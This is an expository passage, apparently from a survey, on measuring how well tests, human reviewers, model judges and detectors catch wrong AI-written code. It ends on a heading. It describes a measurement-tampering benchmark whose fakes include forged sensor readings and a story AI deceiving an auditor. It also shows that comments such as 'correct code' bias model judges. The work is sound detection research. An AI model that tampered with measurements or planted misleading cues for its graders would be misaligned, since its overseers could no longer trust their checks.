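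Agreement among programs is much weaker evidence than disagreement. On MBPP, the average error was still 19% on tasks where the programs agreed, compared with 30% overall, because the samples sometimes shared the same mistake. Ten copies of `2 * x` would agree on every input, even if the program were wrong. Shared mistakes are a particular concern among outputs that have already passed a check, because a test suite removes many of the programs that would have disagreed. A producer that has learned one way to pass may also write the same wrong program every time. Valentin and colleagues measured detection on all generated programs, not only on those that had passed a check.

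### Human inspection

People can read the requirement, question the reference and recognise a valid alternative, but their time is expensive. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which OpenAI obtained at least six reviews of each task from experienced engineers, or at least 828 in total. OpenAI chose tasks on which models had performed inconsistently, so the share of faulty tasks it found does not apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark. Rajan reports that developers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or about 50 minutes per task.

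In *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), an auditor who had not written the tasks checked the reference solutions of 138 candidate Python tasks for errors and tried to write wrong solutions that passed each task's tests. The auditor succeeded on 59 tasks. The team then repaired the tasks and tests and regraded 1,890 stored programs.

The repair changed the labels of 170 programs, or 9.0%, with 83 going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. An average can therefore stay almost the same when many labels are corrected, and wrong labels can distort a comparison between models more than they distort the average.

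Inspecting an output can't show whether it meets a requirement that nobody wrote down. Wang and colleagues had the issue, the reference patch, the developers' tests and a new test showing the exact difference, yet they could not decide on two-thirds of the patches they inspected. One author labelled the patches and consulted another only on ambiguous cases. Reporting a separate "undecided" category is more informative than forcing a choice, because readers can then calculate the results with all undecided cases counted as correct and with all of them counted as wrong.

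### Model judges as labellers

A language model can read thousands of programs for little money and needs neither tests nor a reference. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to judge 2,686 Java and Python functions and compared the verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted half of the wrong functions. The researchers had first removed tasks with unusable tests, including nine Java tasks whose tests an empty function passed.

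Details that have no effect on what a program does can also influence the verdict. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took one correct and one wrong human-written solution to each of 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages. They then changed only comments, variable names or unused code. For GPT-4o judging Python, the error rates were:

| Change to the program | Missed-fault rate | False-alarm rate |
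|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 44.6% | 12.7% |
| Comment suggesting that the author is a beginner | 29.0% | 20.4% |
| Comments describing a different task | 17.5% | 39.5% |

Asking judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not remove the bias. Both studies used models that are now old, so their error rates should not be applied to current judges.

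More recent audits still find unreliable verdicts. *Veritas* examined the judge that grades answers in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for AI agents. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given the same input twice, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Rajan used a model judge to decide whether a new test would accept the reference patch and reject a particular wrong one. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the test, 30 were wrong.

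Repeating a judgement and taking a majority vote reduces random variation in the verdict but not a bias that all the votes share. Using several different judges helps less than using the same number of independent judges would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes. In Rajan's audit of training data, the model reviewers had a narrower task. They saw only patches that had behaved differently from the reference when run, and they could dismiss a difference as harmless but could not flag other patches. A lenient reviewer could still lower the estimated rate of faulty patches.

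### Correcting the rate for labelling errors

Extended tests also mislabel some correct samples as wrong. In the MBPP figures that Gupta and Joshi report, only about half of the samples that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were actually wrong. Out of 1,000 samples that the extended suite rejected, the original tests would accept 153, of which about 77 would be wrong. If the other 847 are all wrong, the original tests missed 77 of 924 wrong samples, or about 8%. That is roughly half the 15.3% obtained by assuming that every sample the extended suite rejected is wrong.

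The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, adjusts an observed rate when the labelling procedure's own error rates are known. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, then

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

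Suppose an audit with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 15% of passing outputs. The corrected rate of wrong outputs is (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75, or 13.3%. In 1,000 passing outputs, the audit misses about 27 wrong ones and flags about 43 correct ones, so the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

Because most of the outputs are correct, the result depends heavily on specificity. With the same 15% flagged:

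| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 13.3% |
| 60% | 95% | 18.2% |
| 80% | 90% | 7.1% |
| 80% | 85% | 0% |

At a specificity of 85%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. An auditor therefore needs to estimate specificity well, by running the procedure on many outputs known to be correct. The correction also does not change individual labels. In the first row, about 29% of the flagged outputs are correct, and the formula does not show which ones.

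Both of the judge's error rates must be measured on outputs like those in the audit. Suppose two models each write 10% wrong programs, but one writes no comments and the other adds the comment "correct code" to every program. Based on Moon and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o as the judge would flag about 20% of the first model's programs and 12% of the second's, so the second would look better although both are equally reliable. Correcting the second model's figure with error rates measured on uncommented code would give an estimated share of wrong programs below zero.

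### How many outputs to audit

A random audit that finds no faults gives an upper bound on the fault rate, and a larger sample gives a tighter bound. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the probability that n random outputs are all correct is (1 − p)^n. For n = 300 and p = 1%, this is about 4.9%, so if an audit of 300 outputs finds no faults, the upper bound is about 1% at 95% confidence. This bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs. Valentin and colleagues use the same formula to decide how many samples to test for disagreement.

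The rule assumes the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor catches only 80% of faults, the same clean audit bounds the fault rate at about 1.25%. The rule also assumes the audited outputs are a random sample of the outputs of interest, so a clean audit of one model's patches doesn't bound the fault rate for another model's.

When an audit does find faults, the Rogan–Gladen correction increases the sampling error. If the 15% in the example came from 45 flagged outputs out of 300, its margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.75 raises this to 5.4 points, so the corrected rate lies between about 8% and 19%, even if sensitivity and specificity are known exactly.

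The sample should include outputs that the labelling method did not flag, because any faults it missed are among them. Wang and colleagues inspected only patches on which PatchDiff had found a difference. Another 594 patches passed the developers' tests and showed no difference under PatchDiff. If a random 300 of those had been inspected and all found correct, the rule would have given an upper bound of about six wrong patches among the 594.

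## Testing a detector on passing outputs only

An evaluator who has labels for a sample of passing outputs can measure how well a detector tells the correct ones from the fakes. Most detectors give each output a score, and a higher score means the output is more likely to be correct. The Real vs Fake AUROC, which Roger and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how often these scores rank a correct output above a fake one.

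The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one real positive and one fake positive, in which the real one scores higher, with a tie counting as half. If three real positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake positives score 0.7 and 0.2, there are six pairs. The real positive scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Only the order of the scores matters, so the result would be the same if the top score were 0.71 instead of 0.9. A detector that gives every output the same score gets 0.5, and a result below 0.5 means that fakes tend to score higher than correct outputs.

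AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of fakes accepted (the missed-fault rate) as the acceptance threshold changes. The AUROC is therefore also the share of correct outputs accepted, averaged over every missed-fault rate from 0 to 100%. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 accepts two of the three correct outputs and no fakes. Lowering it to 0.4 accepts the third correct output, but also the fake at 0.7. The detector therefore accepts two-thirds of correct outputs at missed-fault rates below 50% and all of them above that, and the average is again 5/6.

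### How failing outputs inflate the score

Suppose a producer writes 1,000 programs. The tests reject 500 wrong ones and accept 100 fakes and 400 correct programs. A detector that merely repeats the test result gives every pass a 1 and every failure a 0. Against the 500 failures, a correct program always scores higher, and against the 100 fakes it always ties. Over all outputs, the AUROC is

(500 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) / 600 = 0.92

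Among outputs that pass the tests, the detector scores every pair equally, so its AUROC is 0.5. Only this AUROC, computed on passing outputs alone, shows that the detector adds nothing to the tests.

The figure for all outputs is a weighted average of how well the detector separates correct programs from failures and how well it separates them from fakes. Here the failures have five times the weight of the fakes, which can put detectors in the wrong order:

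| Detector | AUROC against failures | AUROC against fakes | AUROC over all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the test result | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Recognises failures but tends to score fakes above correct programs | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Separates both kinds of wrong program moderately well | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Only the last detector is worth running after the tests, even though it has the lowest overall score. The Real vs Fake AUROC covers only passing outputs, so it doesn't measure how often the tests fail correct programs.

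### Trusted and untrusted data

Roger and colleagues used the metric for a setting where the developer has no labelled fakes to learn from. The trusted data consists of examples that are simple enough for people to understand and whose measurements are always right. The untrusted data is harder and more varied, and it contains fakes, but the developer sees only the measurements. This could happen when a model first learns by imitating people and is then trained with reinforcement learning, after which its actions may become hard to follow. The researchers kept the true labels of the untrusted examples mainly for scoring the detectors and for training a comparison detector that shows what is achievable.

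They built four datasets. Each example comes with several measurements, and it passes if all of them are positive.

| Dataset | Measurements | How a fake passes | Fakes in training set | Fakes in validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three printed properties of the vault | Code removes the diamond and forges the readings | 10% | 40% |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's predictions of three audit findings | An AI in the story deceives the auditor | 13% | 13% |
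| Text properties | GPT-4's answers to three questions about a rewritten text | Unrelated rules add similar content | 2% | 21% |
| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests | The tests do not expose the bug | 5% | 40% |

The training percentages are shares of the untrusted examples for diamonds and function correctness, and of all examples for the other two.

The diamond programs combine actions from 105 hand-written templates. Trusted programs use only the 29 easy templates, which never produce a fake, while untrusted programs can also use the 76 hard ones. In the stories, an AI has to make a certain profit by a deadline and describes its plan. GPT-4 then predicts what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank, and reading the transaction records. GPT-4 also answers a separate question about whether the money is really in the account, and that answer is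 the true label. In one fake, the AI builds a copy of the bank's website and tricks the auditor into using it.

The text dataset is more contrived. Each example has a passage from the web and a list of rules for rewriting it, such as adding hopeful anticipation if the tone is technical. The detector must determine whether the condition of the last rule holds. If it does, that rule adds expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The measurements cover positive emotions, predictions and film references in the rewritten text. Other rules can add all three, so an example can pass even when the last rule didn't apply.

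Function correctness, the dataset with the `2 * x` example, is the closest of the four to checking AI-written code. Its trusted functions have at most four lines. Many of the wrong functions are AI-written programs with a deliberate bug, such as a missing edge case. For most problems, GPT-4's program served as the correct solution and also supplied the expected test outputs, so a mistaken solution would pass its tests and count as correct. Roger and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of these solutions are wrong. If 5% of the real positives were wrong, even a perfect detector would score about 0.975.

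Raising the share of fakes in a validation set makes the AUROC more precise. It doesn't change the expected value, because each comparison uses one real positive and one fake whatever the mix. The validation set for the stories has only about 88 fakes and 108 real positives, so by a standard approximation an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

The diamond validation set leaves out programs in which the diamond is still there but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. Such programs make up half of the generated data and remain in the training set. Roger and colleagues excluded them from validation because either verdict on them would be acceptable, since a detector could discourage tampering by flagging all of it or only the tampering that hides a missing diamond. The diamond results therefore do not show how often a detector would flag a program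 that tampers but keeps the diamond safe.

Nobody trained a producer to get past the detectors either. The fakes came from templates, prompts and deliberate bugs, so the AUROCs measure how well the detectors perform on fakes that weren't designed to avoid detection.

### Methods for detecting fakes without labelled examples

Every method starts from a pretrained language model, and most first train it to predict the measurements from the text of an example. To predict that a forged reading will be positive, the model may have to detect that the code forged it. If so, the numbers inside the model that represent the example may also indicate whether the outcome is real. A probe is a simple linear classifier trained on these numbers to extract that information.

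One simple baseline trains the model on trusted examples alone to predict whether all measurements are positive, in the hope that it learns to recognise the true outcome. A second trains the model to predict measurements on all the data and uses its confidence in a pass as the score. This works if the model is less sure of a pass when something is odd. A slightly more elaborate method keeps the second model fixed and trains a new probe on the trusted examples.

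Probing for evidence of tampering uses failed tampering attempts, which leave conflicting measurements. For example, if a program replaces the diamond with a hard rock but forges nothing else, the hardness reading is positive and the others are negative. The method trains a probe to separate these untrusted examples from trusted examples, which contain no tampering. It then applies the probe to passing outputs, on the assumption that successful tampering looks similar to failed tampering inside the model.

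The dirtiness probe learns to separate trusted passes from untrusted ones. The untrusted passes include both real positives and fakes, but if the fakes are more unusual, the probe should assign them a higher probability of being untrusted.

Real positives and fakes have both passed, so information about whether an example passed can't separate them. Probing after concept erasure (PACE) therefore deletes the direction along which passing and failing examples differ on average. It then trains a probe to predict passes on the trusted data, where a pass and a true outcome always coincide. With the pass direction gone, the probe may learn to detect the true outcome instead.

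Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model as well as the probes. The model learns to predict each measurement on all the data, but it learns the combined verdict (whether all measurements are positive) only from trusted examples and untrusted examples that fail. Training therefore never rewards it for giving a fake a positive combined verdict.

### Results on the four datasets

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamonds. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how these methods compare with a probe trained on the true labels. The methods fall well short of that probe according to the results section but come close to it according to the summary table.

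Further tests on the diamonds suggest that the detectors pick up general patterns in the programs. The AUROCs were about as high on programs built from hard templates that were left out of the training data. They also changed little when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, so the model's earlier knowledge of Python contributed little. But all the programs came from a small set of templates, and Roger and colleagues warn that success on this dataset may depend on patterns that more realistic data lacks.

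The explanation for exclusion fine-tuning was not well supported. It relies on the model continuing to predict individual measurements on untrusted passes, but a version without that part scored 0.90, slightly above the full method.

On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best, ahead of the dirtiness probe and PACE, but it did far worse than a probe trained on true labels, which was almost perfect. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Probes trained on the trusted stories without erasure scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes. A developer would need labels to discover that such a ranking was backwards and reverse it.

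On an easier version of the stories, both the dirtiness probe and the best method, probing for evidence of tampering, separated the two kinds almost perfectly. Probing for evidence of tampering failed on another version, in which the researchers added a statement to each story of whether the auditor would find such evidence. The probe could then do well in training by predicting whether the auditor would notice anything, but the auditor notices nothing when tampering succeeds. Training the entire model for the same task worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 for some versions.

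Probing for evidence of tampering and the dirtiness probe both did better than chance and the baselines on text properties, but both scored well below the probe trained on true labels.

On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues mainly attribute this to the task's difficulty, since the model was poor at predicting both test results and correctness. The dataset also lacks the evidence that the best method needs, because a function that passes some tests and fails others may just have an ordinary bug, whereas conflicting measurements in a diamond program are almost always caused by tampering. In addition, all trusted functions are short, so a probe that compares them with untrusted ones could do well in training by recognising short functions.

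The methods therefore failed on the dataset most like the problem of checking AI-written code. The model was a 2-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, which dates from 2022, so the failure does not show how the methods would do with a current coding model. The successes elsewhere should also be read with some caution, because the researchers used the true labels to choose which methods to present in the main text.

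### Later work

Few later studies have reused this benchmark. One that has is *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). It studies shortcuts that agree with the right answer on every training example, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone which of the two a model has learned. The trusted sets have this property because a pass and a true outcome always coincide in them. The paper's method learns a set of candidate concepts instead of only one.

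Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied the related problem of recognising when a model reaches its output in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained detectors on models' internal features to flag examples that differed substantially from the training environment. The detectors separated normal from anomalous examples well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, which matches the uneven results on the four datasets. The researchers conclude that such detectors may be useful where little is at stake but probably need to improve before high-stakes use.

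*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also starts from a trusted set of normal examples. It uses influence functions to judge whether a new output comes from the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones. These functions estimate how much two examples depend on the same model parameters.

### Setting a threshold without labels

The AUROC measures a ranking, but using the detector requires a decision about which outputs to reject or inspect. Roger and colleagues describe a way to set a threshold from the scores alone:

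1. Score all the outputs that passed the check.
2. Fit a mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the scores.
3. Treat the lower distribution as the fakes and the upper one as the real positives.
4. Place the threshold so that 5% of the lower distribution lies above it, and flag everything below the threshold.

For example, if the lower distribution had a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold would be 0.30 + 1.645 × 0.10, or about 0.46. On the diamond data, the procedure came close to its target missed-fault rate of 5% without using any labels. The actual rate was 3.8% when probing for evidence of tampering and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe, so it caught slightly more fakes than intended.

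The procedure depends on the scores forming two groups. Roger and colleagues expect more difficulty with real data, where different kinds of fake may form several groups. If fakes are rare, the lower group is hard to locate because it contains few scores. If the detector ranks fakes above correct outputs, as some probes did on the stories, the procedure will flag the correct outputs and accept the fakes.

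A low missed-fault rate can also require many false alarms, even when the AUROC is high. Suppose the scores of fakes and of real positives follow two Gaussians of equal width. The AUROC then determines how far apart they are, and so how many correct outputs fall below a threshold that misses 5% of fakes:

| Real vs Fake AUROC | Correct outputs flagged when 5% of fakes get through |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% |
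| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.93 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

The scores on the diamond data may not have this shape, so the 33% is not an estimate for the detector that scored 0.93 there. But it shows that a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 can flag a third of all correct work.

Unlike precision, the AUROC does not change with the base rate. In the text properties training set, about 9% of untrusted passes are fakes, compared with about 49% in the validation set. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and flags 33% of correct outputs would have the same AUROC on both sets, but its precision would be about 22% on the training set and 73% on the validation set.

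### Equal AUROCs with different errors

The AUROC counts one misranked pair whenever a fake scores above a correct output, whether the fake scored unusually high or the correct output unusually low. Which of these happened matters a lot when choosing a threshold.

Suppose detector A scores 10% of fakes above every correct output and the other 90% below every correct output. Detector B scores 10% of correct outputs below every fake and the other 90% above every fake. Both have an AUROC of 0.90.

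| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught with no false alarms | 90% | 0% |
| Correct outputs flagged when catching at least 95% of fakes | 100% | 10% |

Detector A is excellent if missing one faulty output in ten is acceptable, but useless if the limit is one in twenty. Detector B can meet the stricter limit, but in doing so it flags a tenth of the correct outputs.

The AUROC doesn't show this difference because it averages over all missed-fault rates equally. If at most 5% of fakes may get through, only missed-fault rates from 0 to 5% matter, and the other 95% of the average comes from thresholds that let too many fakes through. Between 0 and 5%, A accepts no correct outputs, while B accepts 90% of them.

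## Setting the costs, the threshold and the summary figure

The best threshold for a detector depends on the cost ratio, the harm of a missed fault relative to that of a false alarm.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Suppose the probability that a particular output is wrong is p. Accepting the output does harm only if it is wrong, and rejecting it does harm only if it is correct. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and the cost ratio is r, then

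expected cost of accepting = p × r

expected cost of rejecting = 1 − p

Accepting is cheaper when p × r is less than 1 − p, which gives the rule

accept if p < 1 / (1 + r)

A cost ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10%, and a ratio of 99 gives 1%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule in a more general form and points out that acting on the less likely possibility can be best. At a ratio of 9, for instance, the rule rejects an output with an 80% chance of being correct.

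The ratio can differ from one output to the next. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, and the bank also loses its 2% fee. For a $100 payment, a missed fraud costs $120 more than a caught one and a false alarm costs $22, so the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is above about 15%. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold falls to about 4%. A change to payment code and a change to an internal script likewise need different thresholds.

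The rule needs accurate probabilities, but many detectors produce scores that are only good for ranking outputs. One remedy is to test different thresholds on labelled data. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on a validation set and kept the best, though they warn that this method is sensitive to changes in the data. Moving the threshold also can't fully repair a poor model. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that if the model cannot represent the true probabilities, the cost ratio affects which model is best to train as well as which threshold is best.

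A change in the base rate also makes the probabilities wrong. Elkan gives a correction, which is easiest to apply to odds:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose a detector trained on a set in which half the outputs were wrong gives an output a 30% chance of being wrong. If only 10% of outputs are wrong where the detector is used, the corrected probability is about 4.5%. At a cost ratio of 9, this correction changes the decision from reject to accept. It assumes that only the mix has changed and that wrong outputs look the same as before, which is false if the producer has learned to make more convincing fakes.

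### Paying for a closer review

Often there is a third option, such as asking an engineer to read the code. If a review costs k, in units of one false alarm, and always finds the truth, it is the cheapest option when

k / r < p < 1 − k

With a cost ratio r of 9 and a review that costs a fifth as much as a false alarm, review is the best choice for any output whose probability of being faulty is between about 2% and 80%. Outputs below that range are safe enough to accept without review, and those above it should be rejected without review. If a review cost more than r / (1 + r) times as much as a false alarm, or 0.9 times here, it would never be the best choice.

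Real reviewers miss faults. If this reviewer overlooks 20% of them but raises no false alarms, the range shrinks to between about 3% and 29%. The upper limit moves much more than the lower one because an overlooked fault gets accepted at a cost of nine units, a risk that rejecting the output avoids. It may therefore be better to reject a suspicious output even when a review costs little.

### Estimating the cost ratio

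The harm of an error is how much worse the result is than if the same output had been judged correctly. Suppose that a false alarm wastes half an hour of an engineer's time. Later reviewers find 80% of missed faults, which take one hour each to deal with, and the other 20% reach users and take 20 hours each. A missed fault then takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 hours on average. Fixing it immediately would have taken 0.3 hours, so the miss adds 4.5 hours, nine times as much as a false alarm. If only 10% of missed faults reached users, the ratio would fall to 5.2.

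A team's current practice gives a second estimate of the ratio. If engineers reject a change only when they think the chance of a fault is above 25%, they are treating a missed fault as three times as bad as rejecting a good change. If this ratio is far from the one estimated from hours or money, either the estimate or the practice may need revising.

Unless every outcome is measured from the same baseline, cost totals are comparable only between detectors that examined the same outputs. Elkan illustrates this with a cost table that accompanied a German loan dataset. The table assigns a cost of 5 to a loan that isn't repaid, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. A bank that makes each of the two correct and two incorrect decisions once has a total cost of 6, and a bank that lends to four customers who all repay has a total of 0. The first bank's assets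 fall by 4 and the second's rise by 4, so the real difference is 8, not 6. The table counts the profit lost by refusing a good customer but omits the profit earned by accepting one. It still leads to the right decision for each customer, but it misstates the difference between two groups of customers.

### Comparing two detectors by total cost

Consider two new detectors, A and B, and the familiar 1,000 passing outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

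| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 90 | 60 |
| Faults missed | 10 | 40 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Total cost at ratio r | 10r + 180 | 40r + 18 |

Detector A catches 30 more faults than B and raises 162 more false alarms, or 5.4 for each extra fault. A therefore has the lower total cost only if a missed fault costs more than 5.4 times as much as a false alarm. The engineering example's two estimates of this cost ratio are 9 and 5.2, one above 5.4 and one below, so the choice of detector depends on how many missed faults reach users.

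When the ratio is uncertain, an evaluator can report which option is cheapest over each range. The options should include accepting everything, which costs 100r, and rejecting everything, which costs 900:

| Cost ratio | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Accept everything |
| 0.3 to 5.4 | Detector B |
| 5.4 to 72 | Detector A |
| Above 72 | Reject everything |

Someone who knows only that the ratio is between 10 and 50 can choose A without a better estimate. If the ratio could be anywhere between 2 and 20, they need more information about costs to decide.

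The break-even ratio also has a margin of error. The sample has only 100 faults, so if we treat the two detectors' results as independent, A's lead of 30 could plausibly be from about 19 to 41. The break-even ratio would then lie between about 4 and 9.

The break-even ratio also depends heavily on the base rate. If the detectors kept the same missed-fault and false-alarm rates but only 1% of passing outputs were wrong, A would catch three more faults per 1,000 outputs and raise 178 more false alarms, so the break-even ratio would be about 59.

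### The cost ratios behind common summary figures

Most published comparisons use a single summary figure instead of a total cost. Accuracy counts every error equally, so it corresponds to a cost ratio of 1. Guo and colleagues mention a vulnerability detector that missed 70% of the vulnerable code despite a reported accuracy of over 60%.

The F-score combines precision and recall. Its general form has a parameter β, and higher values favour recall:

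F-beta = (1 + β²) × faults caught / (outputs flagged + β² × all faults)

F1 is the most common F-score. Researchers often describe F2 as giving recall four times the weight of precision, and F3 nine times. Youden's index is a simpler measure, equal to recall minus the false-alarm rate.

These figures disagree about A and B:

| Figure | Detector A | Detector B | Cost ratio it corresponds to here |
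|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 2 to 3 |
| F2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 6 to 7 |
| Youden's index | 0.70 | 0.58 | 9 |
| F3 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 12 to 15 |

The figures that correspond to a ratio below 5.4 favour B, and the others favour A.

F2's "fourfold" weight is not a cost ratio of 4. At that ratio, B costs 178 units and A costs 220, yet A has the higher F2. The weight of four applies to recall and precision, which are shares with different denominators, and not to individual errors. Starting from B, F2 stays the same if each extra fault caught brings about seven extra false alarms. In general, the cost ratio that an F-score corresponds to is

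(1 + β²) / F − 1

where F is the detector's score. For a perfect detector, F is 1 and the ratio is β². The worse the detector, the higher the ratio, so even F1 can favour recall strongly. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), the best models reached an F1 of only about 20% on a demanding benchmark. At that level, F1 treats one missed fault as equal to about nine false alarms.

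Youden's index takes its cost ratio from the class sizes in the sample. With 100 faulty outputs and 900 correct ones, a missed fault lowers the index by 1/100 and a false alarm lowers it by 1/900, so a miss counts 9 times as much. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, make the same point about the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the highest value of Youden's index at any threshold. With 1,000 honest card payments for every fraud, this statistic treats a missed fraud as 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm. That ratio may or may not match the bank's losses, since the rarity of fraud does not make each case more expensive.

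A change in the base rate can therefore reverse a ranking. If 1% of outputs are wrong instead of 10%, Youden's index is still 0.70 for A and 0.58 for B. But F2 falls to 0.18 for A and 0.46 for B, and B now ranks above A on both F2 and F3.

Another figure describes the balance between a detector's errors and ignores their number. Sollenberger, Ali Zada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4VV*, asked language models to judge tests for compilers, half of them with a deliberate mistake. They report "permissiveness", the share of a judge's mistakes that are wrong acceptances:

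permissiveness = missed faults / (missed faults + false alarms)

Detector A's permissiveness is 10 / 190, or 5%, and B's is 40 / 58, or 69%. The figure shows which way a detector errs, but not how often. A detector whose only mistake in 1,000 verdicts is a missed fault scores 100%. The calculation also doesn't control for an uneven mix of valid and invalid files, although Sollenberger and colleagues state that it does. If A had the same error rates but judged equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, its permissiveness would be 33%.

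### Capping one error rate

Some users can tolerate only a certain rate of false alarms. For them, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, designed the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), which is the missed-fault rate after tuning the detector to keep its false-alarm rate below a cap, such as 0.5%. Lower scores are better. They introduced the metric because they considered accuracy and F1 misleading where nearly all code is harmless. The same paper introduced PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues (2024), in *From Generalist to Specialist*, note that users can set the cap to suit the application.

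A cap on the share of correct outputs flagged ignores false alarms below the limit and rules out any detector above it, however many more faults that detector catches, so it does not correspond to any cost ratio. Detectors A and B flag 20% and 2% of correct outputs, so both would need a stricter threshold to meet a cap of 0.5%, and the table does not show which would then catch more faults.

Even under a strict cap, precision depends on the base rate. Guo and colleagues give one vulnerability per 500 functions as an example for C code written by experienced developers. At that rate, if a detector catches half of the vulnerabilities and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, only one in six of the functions it flags is actually vulnerable.

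Checking that a detector stays under a low cap on its false-alarm rate takes many correct outputs. With 900 of them, a cap of 0.5% allows four false alarms. A detector that raised exactly four could have a true rate between about 0.1% and 1.1%.

If the binding limit is on missed faults, the evaluation should cap the missed-fault rate instead and use the false-alarm rate as the score. The minimum catch rates in the earlier payoff example set this kind of cap.

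Partial AUROC applies the same idea to a range of thresholds by averaging only over the missed-fault rates that the user can tolerate, such as 0 to 5%. The two detectors at the end of the previous section had equal AUROCs, but over this range their partial AUROCs are 0 and 0.90. A detector that scores outputs at random gets 0.025 rather than 0.5, so a report should state the range and the chance level. The figure is also noisy because, with 100 fakes in the sample, it depends on the five or so that score highest.

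### Averaging over uncertain costs

Hand and Anagnostopoulos have a more basic objection to AUROC. AUROC can be read as an average cost over many possible cost ratios, using the best threshold for each. They argue that it weights those ratios differently for each detector, because the weights depend on the detector's scores. The relative harm of the two errors depends on the problem, so it should not change with the detector.

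Their alternative, the H-measure, fixes the weights in advance:

1. For each possible cost ratio, find the threshold with the lowest total cost.
2. Average these lowest costs, with more weight on the more plausible ratios.
3. Rescale the average so that a perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.

An evaluator has to choose the weights in step 2. Hand and Anagnostopoulos suggest starting from an expert's best guess at the ratio and adding a number for how certain the expert is. With a best guess of 9, for example, one setting of that number puts 90% of the weight on ratios between about 2.7 and 24. About two-thirds of the total weight lies above 5.4, where detector A has the lower cost.

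Hand and Anagnostopoulos also propose a standard setting for comparisons between studies. The ratio it weights most heavily is the number of correct outputs per wrong one, as in Youden's index, so it has the same problem of giving missed faults more weight when faults are rarer. They recommend also reporting a result with the researcher's own weights.

Critics regard any such weighting as guesswork. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls the H-measure's assumptions arbitrary and cites defenders of AUROC, who show that AUROC is consistent under slightly different assumptions that don't require guessing the costs. The disagreement is mostly about using AUROC to measure cost, and AUROC needs no cost ratio when it is used to measure ranking. But a developer choosing between detectors for a particular use has to consider costs, and stating the weights lets others change them.

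### RealVuln's case for F3

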